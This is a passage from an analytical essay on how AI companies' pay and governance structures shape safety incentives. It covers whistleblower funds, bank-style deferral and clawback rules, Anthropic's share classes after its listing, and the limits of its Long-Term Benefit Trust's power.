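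The 90-day limit comes largely from American tax law, under which one common type of option loses its tax advantages if a former employee exercises it more than three months after leaving. Companies can still allow more time. In 2015, according to press reports, the image-sharing site Pinterest gave employees with at least two years' service seven years after leaving to exercise their options. A longer limit costs other shareholders money, because options that would have lapsed can still be exercised, which dilutes their stakes. It would do little at Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly, and nothing for staff who hold RSUs.

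#### Funds for people who resign or report wrongdoing

A fund could replace some of the unvested equity that employees forfeit when they leave. Replacing all of it would be very expensive. Anthropic's unvested RSUs came to about $85 billion at the offer price, or $16 million per employee, so fully compensating five departing employees with average holdings would cost $80 million. A fund that paid each person $600,000, enough for perhaps two years of ordinary living costs and legal bills, could support 20 people for $12 million. That would help a recent recruit with little saved much more than a colleague who was already rich.

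The fund would have to decide whom to pay. If it paid only people who criticised their employer, it would reward criticism, true or false, and the company could say the critics had spoken up for the money. If it paid everyone who left, most of the money would go to people who were changing jobs anyway. An independent panel could limit payment to employees who had raised a specific concern in good faith, whether publicly or privately.

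One commenter on Scholl's proposal suggested paying evaluators nothing until strong evidence proved them right, and then awarding a huge prize. Another replied that only people with other income could take such a job, and that lenders could put pressure on anyone who borrowed to get by. Evaluators may also never be able to show that they were right, because if a warning leads a company to fix a model before release, the disaster never happens.

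A company could do something similar without a fund by letting unvested equity continue to vest for a year after someone resigns over safety. The engineer who left after two years would keep another $360,000, which would cut her loss from $1.2 million to $840,000. But if the company decided who qualified, it could refuse the critics it most disliked. A rule that covered everyone who left would avoid this but cost more.

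No frontier AI company appears to offer either arrangement. Whistleblower charities like The Signals Network provide support such as legal advice but do not replace lost shares.

### Waiting periods and clawback at banks

Employers can defer part of an employee's pay so that losses have time to appear before it is paid. Under rules that regulators call malus, the employer cancels deferred pay before the employee receives it. Clawback requires the employee to return money already paid.

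Since 2011, EU rules have required banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff whose decisions create significant risks, and 60% of the largest bonuses. At least half of a bonus must be in shares or similar instruments. The minimum deferral was three years and is now four. Britain adopted similar rules and in 2015 made bonuses subject to clawback for seven years after they are awarded. In October 2025 British regulators shortened the longest deferral, which applied to senior managers, to four years.

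In the earlier banking example, an executive earned $50 million a year from a strategy with a 10% yearly chance of collapse, $30 million more than from a safer one. The risk of collapse cost her $10 million a year on average. If she had to wait five years for each payment, a collapse would also destroy about $250 million of deferred pay. Her average yearly loss would rise to $35 million, more than the extra $30 million the riskier strategy paid her.

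#### Whether the bank rules worked

The evidence is moderately encouraging. In a 2021 study, Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna found that British banks added less to the risk of the financial system after the UK tightened its pay rules, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Regulators were also making banks fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money in those years, so it is hard to attribute the lower risk to the pay rules alone.

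In a laboratory experiment published by the Bank of England in 2018, Qun Harris, Misa Tanaka and Emma Soane found that participants took less risk when their bonus was capped or could be taken away later. The effect weakened when participants had to reach a high target to earn any bonus. These measures may therefore work less well at AI companies if executives believe that anything short of winning the race is failure.

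Making staff wait longer for their pay does not always make them more careful. In a 2022 model by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, a moderate compulsory wait reliably makes bank managers more careful only if they have good job offers elsewhere, because the bank must then keep their total pay attractive. In the same model, very long waits make managers less careful. Senior AI researchers have good offers elsewhere, so a moderate wait is more promising for them than a very long one.

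Withholding money is also easier than recovering it. After the fake-accounts scandal at Wells Fargo, the bank's board took about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, $41 million of it in unvested stock.

#### Applying the rules to AI companies

Deferring pay makes the most sense for the few executives who approve releases. Ordinary engineers would have more unvested equity to lose if they resigned in protest. The power to cancel pay could also silence people, as OpenAI's old exit agreements did. A company could limit that danger by listing in advance the conduct that would trigger cancellation, such as hiding a failed safety test, and letting an outside body decide whether it had occurred.

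No AI company appears to have a clawback rule of this kind. Nasdaq requires Anthropic, as a listed company, to have a narrower one that recovers certain executive pay after the company corrects false accounts. That rule covers only pay based on financial results, so it excludes options and RSUs that vest only with length of service, and a dangerous release would not trigger it.

### Votes without money

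Anthropic has left its staff's equity in place but given some formal power to trustees who own none. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as the company's lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under the 2023 design, the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven, according to Zinner.

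The listing left Anthropic with five classes of shares, which separate votes from money in different ways.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Generally none | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
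| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them without anyone else's support. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that a founder keeps a say over the Class F vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share follows the Class A vote. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

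After that, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Outside shareholders would then need longer to replace the directors they can elect, which would protect the board whether it is cautious or reckless.

#### What the trustees can do

The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. Under the 2023 design, they can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets. They do not manage the company or set its strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they wanted a pause, they would have to elect directors willing to order one. The rule against a financial stake applies to the trustees, but listed companies commonly pay directors partly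 in shares.

The right to appoint most of a board's directors may not secure a majority of its votes. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed out in October that one of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's board was empty and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. He would have had the deciding vote if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three.

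The trust had four trustees and one vacant seat at the time of the filing. The trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Weiss warns that disinterested outsiders may know less about a company's technology than its founders do, and may give in to investors or partners who control the money and computing power the company needs.

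The few precedents for letting guardians of a mission override investors are discouraging. In a paper covered by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School found only three companies with this arrangement. It failed at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and broke down at OpenAI in 2023, and the third company is Anthropic.

Anthropic's trustees do have one advantage over OpenAI's non-profit parent, whose own wealth depends on the company it controls.

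#### What staff vote on, and who can overrule the trust

Anthropic lets Class E shares vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". In Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust. Together, these accounts suggest that staff vote on changes to the company's safeguards, including the trust's powers, but not on ordinary business or model releases.

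Morley and colleagues wrote that, from the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. They called this power a failsafe to protect shareholders. Shortly before the listing, loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

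If Mowshowitz is right, founders need their employees' support to overrule the trust. Class E shares would then prevent the founders from removing the trust's powers alone, but would let founders and employees remove them together. The shares pay nothing, but the people who vote them have an average of $44 million in other equity. If the trust's directors ordered a long pause, many of the employees voting on its future would have a financial reason to weaken the trust.

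Staff could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, whatever the voting rules. A formal vote at least allows time for argument and could let people dissent in secret. Anthropic could reduce the conflict further by letting staff votes block changes that weaken the trust, but not help pass them.

Another proposal is for the trust to employ its own safety expert, who would own no Anthropic shares and whom Anthropic could not dismiss. The expert would cost perhaps $2 million a year and could tell the trustees whether a safety test was sound before they chose the directors who would act on it. The expert would still depend on Anthropic for access to its models, so the trust would need the right to inspect them as well as to ask questions.
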